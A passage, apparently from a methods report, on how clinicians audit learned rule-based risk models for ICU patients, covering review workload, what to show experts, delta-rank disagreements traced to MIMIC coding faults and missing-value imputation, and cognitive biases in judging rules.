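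| At least two platelet tests in the first 24 hours, last urea below 9.2, and heart or chest surgery before admission | 3,922 | 1.9% |
| None of the above | 3,220 | 5.9% |

The model had five short rules and an AUC of 0.705. An ordinary decision tree reached 0.686 with 27 rules, and an older rule learner reached 0.647 with 846. The model's lead over the decision tree may be due to chance, since the confidence intervals overlap widely, but its five rules are clearly easier to review than the tree's 27 longer ones. The best black-box model reached 0.752, so using readable rules did reduce accuracy somewhat here.

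The pooling has a weakness that an auditor wouldn't see in the table. The first two rules both involve high urea, and some patients probably meet both. Suppose, for illustration, that 200 patients do, and that 60 of them (30%) needed intensive care again. The two subgroups together would then contain 842 patients and about 159 readmissions, so the model would give anyone who meets both rules a risk of 18.9%. This is lower than the figure for either rule alone, even though these patients are the sickest. The algorithm tries to avoid such cases, but the analyst should still check the real overlaps and show them to the auditor. The last row isn't independent either, because "none of the above" has no meaning without the five rules.

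Clinicians were members of the research team. Van der Meijden is a technical physician and Sesmu Arbous an intensive-care specialist, according to Leiden Bio Science Park's news item *LUMC develops explainable AI to help decide when ICU patients are ready*. The team wrote a short medical explanation for each rule, such as a possible severe infection for the rule about a high white-cell count. No clinicians from outside the team judged the rules, and Yang and colleagues say a user study is necessary before hospitals use the model. The explanations show that specialists can make sense of the rules, which is a much easier test than whether they would have accepted them.

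### How many rules an expert can review

There is little direct evidence on whether people can judge rules one at a time. Liu and colleagues stop at 25 rules so that people can examine them by hand, but they did not test that limit. Ming and colleagues consider their display proven only for fewer than 60 rules and 20 inputs. They tested it with 20 rules and nine participants, none of them a field expert. The participants mostly answered questions about what the rules meant and were not asked whether any rule was right.

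The clinicians who judged 126 rules for Gennatas and colleagues needed about 20 seconds per rule, which gives a rough guide to review time. At that speed, the 846 rules of the older learner would take nearly five hours, and 32,000 rules would take about 178 hours. Filling in a form with four questions and reasons takes much longer. At five minutes per rule, even 126 rules would take ten and a half hours.

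An auditor can shorten the work by accepting a less faithful surrogate. On a credit-risk dataset, Di Castro and Bertini needed a tree with 353 nodes to match one classifier on every case, but only 111 nodes to match it on 94%. If every split has two branches, the larger tree contains 177 rules and the smaller one 56. The auditor has about two thirds less to read, but gets no reliable information on the 6% of cases where the smaller tree and the classifier disagree.

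Another way to shorten the list is to hide rules that cover few cases. In an example with a breast-cancer classifier, Ming and colleagues hide seven of twelve rules by setting a minimum coverage of 1.4%. With 10,000 patients, the same setting could hide a rule that decides the treatment of 139 people. The record should list the hidden rules as undecided, or a later reader may assume the auditor approved them.

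In *Expert-Driven Validation of Rule-Based User Models in Personalization Applications* (2001), Adomavicius and Tuzhilin proposed a third approach, in which an expert accepts or rejects whole groups of similar rules. If 1,000 rules form 50 groups of 20, and the expert spends a minute on each group, the review takes 50 minutes. Judging the rules one at a time, at 20 seconds each, would take about five and a half hours.

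An expert who approves a whole group after reading a few of its rules can approve a bad rule with the rest. If 2% of the rules are bad and they are spread at random, about a third of groups of 20 contain at least one. An expert who reads three rules from a group with one bad rule has only a 15% chance of seeing it. Similar wording is also a poor guide to whether a rule is safe. "Age under 50 and no chronic illness: lower risk" and "age under 50 and asthma: lower risk" could easily end up in the same group, but only the second would be dangerous for deciding which patients to admit.

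Rejecting a group of rules is usually safer than accepting a group. If the law forbids an input, the expert can reject every rule that contains it without reading them all. To accept a group, the expert needs a reason that holds for every rule in it, and the rules' similarity to each other isn't enough.

### What to show with each rule

Written thresholds are easy to misread. In the test by Ming and colleagues, the only errors in matching a rule to its description came from confusing "29 < x" with "x < 29". Their display avoids this by drawing each condition as a shaded range on a small chart of the input's distribution. Even specialists can make this kind of mistake. The Leiden table requires at least two platelet tests for the low-risk surgical group, but Yang and colleagues' text describes the same group as having a low number of platelet tests.

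The Leiden rules show how much a short label can leave out. One condition is written as "Potassium (count/first24h) ≥ 6.0". A doctor who overlooks the word "count" will think of a dangerously high potassium level, but the condition is about how often staff ordered the test. The table also gives no units for urea. A value of 12.1 is high in the units Dutch laboratories use, but an American doctor used to different units might consider it normal. Paraphrases need checking too. Leiden Bio Science Park describes the white-cell group as patients whose count "rises sharply" and who return more than three times as often as average. The rule is about a high count, not a rising one, and the group's return rate of 16.2% is about 2.4 times the average of 6.7%.

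The time when staff recorded an input also matters. Several of the ten rules for length of stay use the number of different diagnosis codes, which Liu and colleagues describe as codes at admission. Hospitals often assign them for billing after the patient has left. If that happened here, the rules use information that nobody has on the first day, and longer stays may have led to more codes. An auditor can raise this problem only if the display shows when staff recorded the codes.

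A threshold tells the expert where a subgroup begins, but not what its members are usually like. Yang and colleagues therefore compare each subgroup's median values with those of all patients. These are some of the values for the rule with the highest risk:

| Measurement | Threshold in the rule | Subgroup median | Median of all patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest urea | 12.1 | 22.2 | 7.5 |
| Breathing rate, last 24 hours | 23.5 | 26.5 | 17.0 |
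| Days in intensive care | None | 9.6 | 1.1 |
| Highest CRP, a marker of inflammation | None | 251.9 | 94.0 |

The medians are those of a patient who has spent more than a week in intensive care with severe inflammation, whereas a doctor who saw only the thresholds might imagine a moderately ill one. In the potassium rule's subgroup, 74% of patients were emergency admissions, against 38% of all patients, which helps explain the frequent tests.

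Typical values can mislead in the other direction. A patient with a urea of 12.5 and a breathing rate of 24 also meets the first rule and gets the same predicted risk as someone far sicker. The expert also needs the thresholds and, ideally, an example of a patient who barely meets them.

Every rule also needs its coverage and the number of cases behind it. If five cases meet a rule and all five had the outcome, the observed risk is 100%, which nobody should believe. A common correction adds one imaginary case for each possible outcome, which gives 6/7, or 86%. For larger subgroups, an approximate 95% interval is

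p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where *p* is the observed risk and *n* the number of cases. For the 494 patients with a risk of 22.3%, it runs from about 18.6% to 26.0%. With 40 patients it would run from about 9% to 35%.

This interval is still too optimistic if the same data produced the rule. An algorithm that tries thousands of candidates keeps those with the most striking percentages, and some are striking only by luck. Obregon (2026), in *RCProb*, replaced the raw percentages in one extraction method with more cautious estimates and tested it on 23 datasets. A standard penalty for confident wrong predictions fell by a median of 72% for random forests and 63% for another type of tree ensemble, with no detectable change in how well the rules classified cases. So a rule set can classify cases correctly even when its percentages are very inaccurate.

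The best remedy is to recalculate each rule's risk on cases the algorithm has not used. The rows of the Leiden table add up to 10,627 patients, fewer than the 12,172 in the data, so they apparently describe only the 9,737 training patients. The table's risks may therefore be somewhat too extreme.

Finally, the expert should know how the analyst filled in missing values. Yang and colleagues replaced missing measurements with the average. If the average for the last urea test was below 9.2, a patient without that test would be counted as having low urea and could end up in the low-risk group. The display should show how many members of a subgroup meet a condition only because of a filled-in value.

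### What to withhold until the expert has answered

An expert who already knows a subgroup's risk can usually explain it. In its notes, the Leiden team attributes frequent potassium tests in the group with a 13.1% risk to possible instability, and frequent platelet tests in the group with a 1.9% risk to routine monitoring of stable patients. A specialist could probably also have explained the two percentages if they had been swapped.

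For this reason, the expert should first make a blind assessment, estimating the subgroup's risk without seeing the risk observed in the data or the model's prediction. This affects when the expert should see each fact.

| Fact | Example from the first Leiden rule | When to show it |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions, with units and time of recording | Highest urea during the whole stay | At once |
| Number of cases and coverage | 494 patients, 5.1% of the training data | At once |
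| Typical values beside the population's | 9.6 days in intensive care, against 1.1 | At once |
| Treatment of missing values | Average filled in | At once |
| Observed risk and its interval | 22.3%, from 18.6% to 26.0% | After the estimate |
| The model's prediction or the rule's weight | 22.3% if no other rule applies | After the estimate |
| Explanations and verdicts from other people | Possible kidney and breathing failure | After the estimate |

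The interval has to be withheld at first because its midpoint reveals the risk, but the expert can already see from the number of cases whether the subgroup is large or small. In a rule list, the expert also needs to see the conditions of the earlier rules from the start, but not their predictions. The population's average risk can also be shown from the start, since an expert can't sensibly call a subgroup "high-risk" without knowing what is normal.

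## Collecting expert verdicts and tracing disagreements

The intensive-care study by Gennatas and colleagues is the fullest example of a blind assessment, because the researchers also investigated the rules on which the experts' verdicts differed most from the data. Some of the differences came from faults in MIMIC, a public database of hospital records that had been cited more than 10,000 times by the end of 2018.

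### How the clinicians judged the rules

The records of the 24,508 patients came from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston and covered the years 2001 to 2008. The classifier predicted deaths in hospital from inputs such as age, heart rate, blood pressure, several blood tests and the type of admission. For each measurement, the researchers used the worst value from the first 24 hours. Each of the 126 rules used three to five inputs.

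The fifteen clinicians worked at the University of California San Francisco, some in intensive care and others as hospitalists, who look after patients throughout a hospital stay. The researchers invited them by email, showed them an instruction video and paid them $100 each, or $1,500 in total. All fifteen answered every question, and the whole review took about ten hours of their combined time.

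A website showed the rules one at a time in random order. The top row gave the median and range of each input in the rule's subgroup, and the row below gave the same figures for all patients. The condition "age at most 73.65", for example, appeared as a median of 56.17 with a range from 16.01 to 73.65. The clinicians did not see how many patients in the subgroup had died. They answered on a five-point scale how belonging to the subgroup changes the risk of death compared with all patients:

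| Answer | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | Highly decreases the risk |
| 2 | Moderately decreases it |
| 3 | No effect |
| 4 | Moderately increases it |
| 5 | Highly increases it |

The clinicians' times varied widely, averaging 41 minutes with a standard deviation of 19. A clinician one standard deviation faster than average spent only about ten seconds on each rule.

Doctors probably find it easier to say that a group is at higher risk than to put a percentage on it. But "highly increases" has no fixed meaning, and one doctor may use it for a doubled risk and another only for a fivefold one.

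An audit should also record who the experts are and what they know. In *What Makes An Expert?*, Díaz and Smith reviewed 112 publications on machine-learning systems that involved experts and found that many didn't define "expert". In this study the experts came from a different hospital than the data, which may have helped. A Boston nurse who knew how the local staff filled in a form might have adjusted her estimates to match, which would have reduced the disagreement that exposed the form's problem.

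### Delta rank

The clinicians' answers and the death rates are on different scales, so Gennatas and colleagues compared rankings. They averaged the fifteen answers for each rule and ranked the rules from lowest to highest estimated risk. They also ranked them by empirical risk. The difference is the delta rank:

delta rank = rank by empirical risk − rank by experts' estimate

A rule that comes 30th by empirical risk and 79th by the experts' estimate has a delta rank of −49. A negative delta rank means that the experts think the subgroup is in more danger than the data suggest, and a positive one means that they think it is in less. (The paper's methods section subtracts the other way round, but its table of disputed rules follows the formula above.)

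On the whole, the clinicians ranked the rules well. When the researchers divided the rules into five groups by the clinicians' ranking, the average death rate rose from each group to the next. Ranking the 126 rules at random would have misplaced them by an average of 42 places. The clinicians misplaced the rule whose risk they overestimated most by 49 places.

Ranks hide errors that affect every rule equally. If all fifteen clinicians rated every subgroup one point too high, no delta rank would change. Ranks can also exaggerate small differences. If twenty rules have death rates between 10% and 11%, a difference of one percentage point can put a rule twenty places off.

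A fault in one input can also create disagreements about rules that don't use that input. Suppose a coding error moves 30 rules from the top of the data's ranking to the bottom. The other 96 rules then move up 30 places, so even experts who had ranked every rule correctly would get a delta rank of +30 on each of those 96. The analyst should therefore recalculate all the ranks after correcting any fault in the data, before going on to the next disagreement.

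Gennatas and colleagues investigated the rules outside the middle 90% of delta ranks, which meant six rules at each end. This is a practical way to limit the work, but it flags about a dozen rules however well the experts and the data agree. It also misses faults that produce only moderate gaps, so it would be sensible to check a few rules from the middle too.

### How much weight a disagreement deserves

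If all the experts think the data are wrong about a rule, that is stronger evidence than if half of them do. The researchers measured how far the clinicians agreed with each other by the standard deviation of their answers to each rule, and suggested this penalty:

penalty = |delta rank| / standard deviation

With a gap of 40 places, the penalty is 80 if the standard deviation is 0.5 and 40 if it is 1. The penalty then goes into the regression that sets the rules' weights:

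error + λ × Σ (penalty × |weight of rule|)

This is the lasso with a different penalty for each rule. The rule with a penalty of 80 is penalized twice as much per unit of weight, so it has to reduce the error by more to stay in the model. The analyst sets how far to trust the experts by choosing λ. When λ is zero, the experts' answers have no effect, and when it is very high, only rules with a delta rank of zero stay in the model.

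If all fifteen clinicians give the same answer, the standard deviation is zero, and dividing by it makes the penalty infinite even if the gap is only one place. Answers near the ends of the scale also have less room to vary, so the formula tends to penalize disagreement about very high or very low risks more heavily.

The paper's "soft" version avoids most of this. It starts with an ordinary penalty on every rule and multiplies it by

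1 + γ × |delta rank| / (standard deviation + 4 × largest standard deviation of any rule)

where γ sets how much disagreement counts. Suppose the largest standard deviation is 1.2. A gap of 40 then adds 7.5γ if the clinicians' standard deviation is 0.5 and 6.9γ if it is 1. In the simple formula, the same change halved the penalty. Here, the clinicians' agreement with each other can never change the added part by more than 20%. The soft version also shrinks the weights of disputed rules without removing the rules.

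Neither formula shows whether the experts agree because they are right. *Expert-augmented machine learning for predicting extubation readiness*, the later study of children that used the same method, warns that experts may share a bias.

### What the disagreements revealed

These are five of the twelve rules that Gennatas and colleagues investigated, with the main conditions in plain words:

| Subgroup | Delta rank | Explanation in the study |
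|---|---|---|
| Coma score of 13 or less, heart rate of 106 or less | −49 | Clinicians overrated the danger |
| Aged about 75 or over, coma score of 14 or 15 | −48 | Clinicians overrated old age |
| Coma score of 8 or less, heart rate of 93 or more | −43 | Intubated patients had the lowest coma score |
| High bilirubin and high blood urea nitrogen, coma score of 9 or more | +37 | Clinicians underrated the blood tests |
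| High oxygen ratio, heart rate of 107 or more | +39 | Most of the patients with these values were intubated |

The coma score is the Glasgow Coma Scale, which adds up points for opening the eyes, speaking and moving. It runs from 3 to 15, and a low score normally means a patient hardly responds to anything. An intubated patient, who has a breathing tube in the windpipe, can't speak and may also be sedated. *Limitations of the use of the Glasgow Coma Scale* (Dong and Cremer, 2011) names both problems as reasons the scale is hard to use in intensive care.

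In MIMIC-II, the release of the database that the study used, intubated patients simply had the lowest possible score. Gennatas and colleagues suspected this when they saw that the clinicians thought a group with very low scores was in far more danger than the data suggested. The team that maintains the database confirmed it. The original data did not include intubation, so the researchers found the same patients in a later release, MIMIC-III, and separated them:

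| Group | Patients | Share who died |
|---|---|---|
| Coma score below 8, not intubated | 1,236 | 28% |
| Intubated | 6,493 | 19% |

If all the intubated patients had the lowest score, the two groups together had a death rate of about 20%, and 84% of their members were intubated. The clinicians knew how dangerous a coma is, but the score did not measure comas. A clinician who reads "coma score below 8" thinks of patients like those in the first row, but the rule mostly describes intubated patients like those in the second.

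The clinicians also overestimated the risk for three other rules that combine a low coma score with a fairly low heart rate, including the one with a delta rank of −49. The study treats these gaps as misjudgements by the clinicians. But all three subgroups include patients with the lowest coma scores, so the coding of intubated patients may explain part of the gaps too.

Other databases handle the same difficulty differently. *Early pharmacologic venous thromboembolism prophylaxis and in-hospital mortality in ICU patients* reports that MIMIC-IV, a newer release, gives intubated patients one point for speech and notes the tube as the reason, so a fully awake patient can score at most 11 of the 15 points. *Interpreting traumatic brain injury severity* describes hospital records in which patients who arrived intubated or sedated typically have one point in all three categories, the score of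 someone in a deep coma. *Evaluating the validity of multiple imputation for missing physiological data* treats an intubated patient's speech score as missing. The rule "coma score of 8 or less" would select different patients in each of these datasets, so an auditor has to ask about the coding every time.

The disagreement about oxygen had a more complicated cause. The oxygen ratio is the oxygen pressure in a patient's blood divided by the share of oxygen in the air the patient breathes in. A high ratio means that the lungs are working well, so the clinicians rated these patients as low risk. In the data, two subgroups with high ratios ranked much higher for risk than the clinicians had placed them.

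The ratio was missing for 54% of patients, and the researchers had filled the gaps with the mean, 332.6. The two disputed rules applied to ratios above 336.7 and 342.3, just above the filled-in value, so they excluded every patient without a measurement. The rules seemed to select patients with healthy lungs, but they were selecting patients whose doctors had ordered the test. Of the patients with a measurement, 60% were intubated, compared with 6% of those without one.

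Splitting the subgroup solved the puzzle. Among patients with a ratio above 336.7, 4.6% of those without a breathing tube died, compared with 13% of those with one. If 60% of them were intubated, the overall death rate is

0.6 × 13% + 0.4 × 4.6% = 9.6%

which is close to the 10% that the study gives for the second of the two rules. The clinicians were right about patients who breathed on their own. Intubation was a confounder that none of the 17 inputs recorded, although a model could largely reconstruct it: the researchers predicted from the other inputs who was intubated and were right 97% of the time.

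Gennatas and colleagues credit Rich Caruana and Sarah Tan with noticing earlier that the ratios weren't missing at random. Both later worked on *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2023), which shows how to look for such problems without a panel. The method replaces each missing value with a code that no real patient could have, such as −5, and fits a model that adds up a separate contribution from each input. If values are missing purely by chance, patients with the code should have average risk, so the code should contribute nothing. The test divides the code's estimated contribution by its standard error and checks whether the result is too far from zero to be chance.

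To see how well this works, Chen and colleagues deleted ages from MIMIC-II records. When they deleted 30% at random, the test gave a false alarm in 0.5% of the datasets. When the deletions depended on the patients' other values, the test detected this in 89%. Little's test, which is older, detected it every time but had a false-alarm rate of 5.5%. An analyst can also train a second model to predict which patients lack a value, which may show, for example, that they are mostly the healthier ones.

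The finding about old age looks like plain expert error. In two of the disputed subgroups, the median age was about 81, but the patients were mostly alert and otherwise not in especially bad condition. The clinicians greatly overestimated these patients' risk. Gennatas and colleagues conclude that being over 80 does not by itself make death in intensive care more likely, and suggest that clinicians may need further training on this.

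This is plausible, but a fault in the data may also have contributed. The median oxygen ratio in both subgroups is 332.6, the value the researchers filled in for missing tests. Many of these patients had probably never had the test, presumably because their doctors weren't worried about their breathing. The clinicians saw an ordinary oxygen ratio and couldn't know that it stood for a missing test. A fairer check would compare their estimates with the death rate of old patients who had a measured ratio. Hospitals may also admit the frailest 80-year-olds to intensive care less often, which would make those admitted look unusually robust.

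The clinicians also underrated high bilirubin, a sign of liver trouble, and high blood urea nitrogen in four rules. Earlier studies had linked both to a higher risk of death, so the clinicians were probably wrong here. The size of the gaps is less certain, because if the coding of intubated patients pushed rules with low coma scores down in the ranking based on the data, it pushed other rules up, including these.

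### How to sort a disagreement

A large delta rank shows only that the experts' judgments don't match the data. The cause could be an error in the data, a confounder, an error by the experts or a real discovery, and each needs a different test.

| Possible cause | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Data error | Compare the values with the original records, correct or exclude the doubtful ones, and recalculate | The gap shrinks |
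| Confounder | Split the subgroup by the suspected factor | The experts' estimate fits one part and not the other |
| Expert error | Look at independent data and published research | Both support the data |
| Real discovery | Repeat the count at other hospitals and search for earlier studies | The pattern returns, and earlier research neither reports nor explains it |

Before collecting expert verdicts or tracing disagreements, the auditor recounts each rule's outcomes on cases that the algorithm did not use. In the children's study, the most disputed subgroup had a success rate of 0% in the training data but 20% and 40% in two other sets of patients.

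Data errors should come next because they are usually the quickest to check, and every later test relies on the data. The displayed ranges can hint at them. In three of the disputed rules the heart rate range goes down to 0, and in another the blood pressure range does. Since the inputs are the worst values from the first day, a zero could mean that the patient's heart stopped or that a sensor came loose. Someone with access to the original records could find out which in minutes.

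Once the experts have given their estimates, the analyst can look for confounders by asking them what might explain the gap. A clinician who hears that patients with very low coma scores died less often than expected may well ask whether they were sedated or on a ventilator. The analyst should name the factor before splitting the subgroup, because someone who tries enough splits will eventually find one that fits by luck. If nobody recorded the factor, the rule stays undecided until someone does. Gennatas and colleagues could test their suspicion about intubation only because a later release of the database contained the information.

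If the gap remains after these tests, the experts may be wrong. Asking them again after they have seen the death rate won't settle the question, so outside evidence is needed. The blood tests pass this check because other studies had already found the same link.

A real discovery doesn't have such support yet, so it is hard to distinguish from a confounder that nobody has thought of. Data from several hospitals help, because local habits are unlikely to be the same everywhere. But all the hospitals might treat a group of patients the same way, as with patients who have both asthma and pneumonia. So even a pattern that holds everywhere needs a study of its causes before anyone changes a treatment because of it. None of the twelve disputed rules clearly counts as a discovery. The finding about old age comes closest, but it would first have to survive the check on missing oxygen values.

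### Risk estimates and verdicts

The clinicians in this study estimated risk but were not asked whether a hospital should use the rules. Their estimates, even if accurate, cover only part of the verdict form, which also includes whether a rule is permitted and fair.

Even on safety, the estimate can give false reassurance. Suppose a clinician judges the asthma rule. If she considers only the disease, she will answer that asthma increases the risk of dying from pneumonia, and the large gap will expose the rule. If she also considers that hospitals rush asthmatic patients to intensive care, she may correctly answer that their risk is lower, and she is more likely to do so the better she knows hospital practice. The delta rank will then be close to zero, so it won't flag a rule that would be dangerous for deciding on admissions.

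One remedy is to ask experts for two estimates, one under the care these patients usually receive and one without special care. Comparing the first estimate with the data tests the records. A large difference between the two estimates suggests that treatment is producing the pattern, even if the first matches the data exactly.

After that, the analyst can show the expert the observed risk and ask for the verdict, with a reason for each answer on the form. The analyst should keep the original estimates in the record so that a later reader can see what the expert thought before knowing the observed risk.

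In *Expert Augmented Prediction of Circulatory and Respiratory Instability*, three experts independently scored each of 389 rules from 1 (poor alignment with clinical knowledge) to 3 (strong consistency with clinical practice). These scores are closer to verdicts than risk estimates are, but a score of 1 doesn't show whether the expert doubted the direction of the effect, a threshold or the measurements themselves.

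It is also unclear why some of the rules were removed. The stated policy was to remove rules with an expert score of 1 and accuracy in the lowest third. That could account for at most about 130 of the 389 rules, but 209 were removed, leaving 180. The article mentions that the selection also excluded rules in which the same vital sign was both rising and falling, which may explain some of the other removals. Recording a reason for each rejected rule would have cleared this up.

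### When agreement misleads

A rule can also be wrong when the experts and the data agree on it. Gennatas and colleagues trained one random forest to predict deaths and another to predict the clinicians' answers, and found that both relied most on the oxygen ratio. The clinicians used the ratio because it shows how well the lungs work, but the model predicting deaths used it largely as a proxy for whether a patient was intubated.

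For a subgroup with a low ratio, both reasons point to a high risk, so the experts and the data agree, the delta rank is small, and the rule passes. If the hospital then starts measuring oxygen in every patient, a recorded ratio will be little evidence that a patient is on a ventilator. The rule's predictions could get worse even though the clinicians' reasoning is as sound as before.

Agreement on the size of a risk is therefore weaker evidence than agreement on the reason for it. An auditor can ask the experts which condition influenced their estimate most, then check whether the pattern persists when intubated patients are counted separately from the others. Doing this for every rule would be too much work, but it makes sense for the inputs that most affect the model's predictions and for any input with many missing values, even if no expert has objected to a rule that contains it.

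### What happened when the researchers removed disputed rules

To test whether the clinicians' answers improve predictions, the researchers grouped the rules by the absolute value of the delta rank. They removed the groups one at a time, starting with the most disputed, and trained a model on 70% of the MIMIC-II patients after each removal.

| Patients in the test | Effect of removing the most disputed rules |
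|---|---|
| The other 30% of MIMIC-II | AUC fell |
| The MIMIC-II patients, with recoded values from MIMIC-III | AUC rose |
| New patients from 2008 to 2012 | AUC rose |

When only the 53 rules with the closest agreement remained, performance on the recoded and the new data fell again because the model had lost too many useful rules along with the bad ones. The researchers think they might have got better results if the clinicians had judged all 2,000 candidate rules, but at the same speed this would have taken each clinician almost eleven hours.

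The smaller rule sets also needed less training data. On the MIMIC-III data, models with only the two groups of rules closest to the clinicians' views reached their best performance with about 400 patients, while models with all the rules needed about 800. With 6,400 training patients, the models with fewer rules still had a significantly higher AUC (p = 0.001). This p-value is probably too low, because the ten samples of 6,400 were drawn from about 17,000 patients and must overlap.

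The advantage disappeared when the researchers both trained and tested the models on MIMIC-III. This is expected, because a rule that uses the coma score to detect intubation predicts well as long as the hospital keeps coding intubated patients in the same way. A hospital that tests an expert review on a random part of its own records may therefore conclude that the experts made the classifier worse. Cross-validation will likewise set λ, which controls how far to trust the experts, to zero if it has enough data with the same patterns as the training set. Gennatas and colleagues say that choosing λ requires a separate validation set, ideally from another institution.

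They attribute the gains to the clinicians' causal knowledge, which stays true when the records change. That may be right, but the clinicians' answers could also have helped more narrowly, by removing rules that relied on badly recorded values just before the database team rebuilt the records. The test on recoded values can't separate these explanations, and most of its patients were already in the training data. The test on patients from 2008 to 2012 is more convincing. Removing the same number of rules at random would show how much of the gain comes from having a smaller model.

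All the patients came from the same Boston hospital. It changed its record-keeping software in 2008, so the later patients do test the effect of changed records, but much of the staff and many of the routines were probably the same. Another hospital may admit different people, intubate them at a different stage and order blood tests for different reasons. Several of the disputed rules depended on these habits, so removing those rules might help even more at another hospital. Some of the rules that the clinicians agreed with could also fail there, and a study at one hospital can't show which ones.

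## How experts misjudge rules

A blind assessment shows where an expert and the data disagree, but not why an expert makes a mistake. The intensive-care clinicians, for example, apparently overrated the danger of old age. Psychologists have studied such errors since the 1970s, mostly with puzzles about people, cities and letters of the alphabet. In the most direct experiments on learned rules, the judges were ordinary internet users.

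### What makes a rule look right

Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, tested whether people find short rules more plausible than long ones. They showed people pairs of learned rules that differed in length but had similar accuracy and coverage, and asked which was more plausible. Two rules from their mushroom data are this similar. One predicts that a mushroom is poisonous if it smells foul, and covers 2,160 mushrooms, all of them poisonous. The other has five conditions, including a white veil, a single ring and no bruises, and covers 2,192 mushrooms, also all poisonous.

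The five experiments collected 2,958 usable judgements from 390 online workers in the United States, Britain and Canada, who received seven cents for each. The workers had to pass a quiz and spend at least three minutes on every page. The researchers chose topics where people could understand a rule but not check it, so the workers had to rely on common sense.

The first experiment measured the correlation between the difference in length between two rules and people's preference for one over the other. A correlation of zero means length made no difference, and a positive correlation means people leaned towards the longer rule. In a second experiment, other workers judged the same pairs after a harder quiz.

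| Topic | Rule pairs | Judgements, first experiment | Correlation | Correlation after the harder quiz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic accidents by country | 80 | 408 | 0.05 | Not reported |
| Quality of living in cities | 36 | 184 | 0.20 | −0.03 |
| Film ratings | 32 | 160 | −0.01 | Not reported |
| Poisonous mushrooms | 10 | 250 | 0.37 | 0.28 |

People preferred longer rules for cities and mushrooms, and length made no clear difference for the other two topics. They didn't prefer shorter rules for any topic, although machine-learning researchers often assume that short rules are easier to accept.

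The harder quiz tested whether workers understood the word "and". In some questions, one rule had conditions that excluded each other, so it could never apply, and the right answer was to prefer the other rule. The share of workers who failed the quiz rose from 11% to 31% for cities and from 13% to 44% for mushrooms. Among those who passed, the preference for longer rules disappeared for cities and shrank for mushrooms. Fürnkranz and colleagues conclude that people prefer longer rules partly because they misunderstand "and". That is plausible, but the quiz probably also removed careless workers, so the workers who passed may have just read more attentively.

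A single convincing condition can also make a whole rule look right. In another experiment, workers rated how relevant each input or condition was to the outcome. The relevance of a rule's most relevant condition correlated with the rule's plausibility, at 0.31 for cities and 0.27 for mushrooms. For mushrooms, the average relevance of all the inputs in a rule had a slightly negative correlation with plausibility (−0.11). The traffic rules showed no such effect. If experts read rules in the same way, a clinician who sees "coma score of 8 or less" may decide at once and hardly look at the heart rate in the next condition.

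### What makes a rule look wrong

Good rules can look absurd. In an earlier study by Paulheim, people readily accepted the rule that a city has a high quality of living if it has hosted the Summer Olympics. They gave low ratings to a rule that predicted the same for cities with at least 18 bands and more than one airline founded in 2000, although both rules separated the cities well. People also trusted a rule more if its conditions seemed to belong together. For example, they preferred a rule that combined "European capital of culture" with "many book publishers" to one that combined it with airlines.

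The numbers of bands and airlines may be proxies for a city's size or wealth, so it is reasonable to doubt that the rule would work elsewhere. But the fact that the rule seems strange isn't evidence that the pattern is missing from the data.

Two older studies that Fürnkranz and colleagues discuss suggest that knowing a field might make people prefer longer rules. Kononenko reported in 1993 that medical experts rejected a decision tree's rules as too short and preferred explanations that gave a weight to every input. In 2011, Allahyari and Lavesson asked 100 students to compare models for two topics. The students found larger models easier to understand for labour agreements, which they were expected to know well, and smaller ones easier for contact lenses, which they were expected to know less about. So a doctor may reject an accurate two-condition rule because it omits something she would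 always check. Her objection would be fair if she meant that the omitted factor changes the risk, which an analyst can test by splitting the subgroup by that factor.

### Biases that affect single rules

*A review of possible effects of cognitive biases on interpretation* (Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz, 2018) covers twenty biases that could distort how people read a rule. Most of the evidence comes from psychology experiments unrelated to machine learning, so it shows which errors are likely but gives little indication of how often auditors make them.

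The conjunction fallacy is the belief that two things together are more probable than one of them alone. Tversky and Kahneman described Linda, a 31-year-old philosophy graduate who cares about discrimination, and asked people whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. 85% of them chose the longer description, which sounded more like Linda, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

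For rules, this means that adding a condition can never enlarge a subgroup. Suppose that out of 10,000 patients, 2,000 are over 75, 1,500 have low blood pressure, and 600 are in both groups. The rule "over 75 and low blood pressure" covers 600 patients. But people also use "and" to join groups, as in "she invited friends and colleagues". Someone who reads the rule in that way will imagine

2,000 + 1,500 − 600 = 2,900 patients

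which is almost five times too many. In one experiment about a quarter of the participants understood "and" like this. Writing "patients over 75 who also have low blood pressure" should help, as similar wording did in the Linda problem.

The risk can still rise when a rule gets longer. If 200 of the 2,000 older patients die, their risk is 10%. If 150 of those deaths are among the 600 who also have low blood pressure, the longer rule has a risk of 25%. An auditor can correctly expect this increase and still make the mistake of thinking that the longer rule covers more people or has more evidence behind it.

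People also pay too little attention to sample size. In a well-known puzzle, only 22% of participants realized that days when over 60% of newborns are boys are more common at a small hospital than at a large one. Kliegr and colleagues note that even psychologists who know statistics make this kind of mistake. This mistake is particularly dangerous with learned rules because an algorithm tries so many of them. If the true risk is 10% in every subgroup, a subgroup of ten patients will still show a risk of 30% or more about 7% of the time. Among 2,000 candidate rules that each cover ten patients, about 140 would appear to at least triple the risk. With 100 patients per rule, this would practically never happen.

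Fürnkranz and colleagues tested this bias on learned rules about films. They told one group of workers how many films met each rule's conditions and how many of those the rule predicted correctly. In one pair, the shorter rule predicted that English-language films get bad ratings, and it was right for 518 of 995 films (52%). With the added condition "released in 2010", the rule was right for 29 of 55 (53%). The usual 95% interval is 49% to 55% for the shorter rule and 40% to 66% for the longer one, so the one-point difference is not evidence that the longer rule is more accurate.

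Across all the film rules, people preferred rules with higher percentages when they could see the numbers (a correlation of 0.24, against 0.00 for workers who had not seen them). The number of films behind a rule had no clear effect on either group. The workers who saw the numbers were shown counts as well as percentages, and still ignored how large the counts were. This casts some doubt on the common advice, also given by Kliegr and colleagues, to replace percentages with plain counts such as "80 out of 100". Giving people a tool may work better. In another experiment, financial auditors who received a formula for sample size chose larger samples than those who relied on intuition. For rules, the interval shown after the blind assessment could be that tool.

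Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. An auditor checking a rule about high urea will probably think of patients who had high urea and died. The auditor would test the rule better by also thinking of patients who recovered despite high urea or died with normal urea. Auditors may also look for reasons to approve each rule if they trust the developers, or to reject it if they don't.

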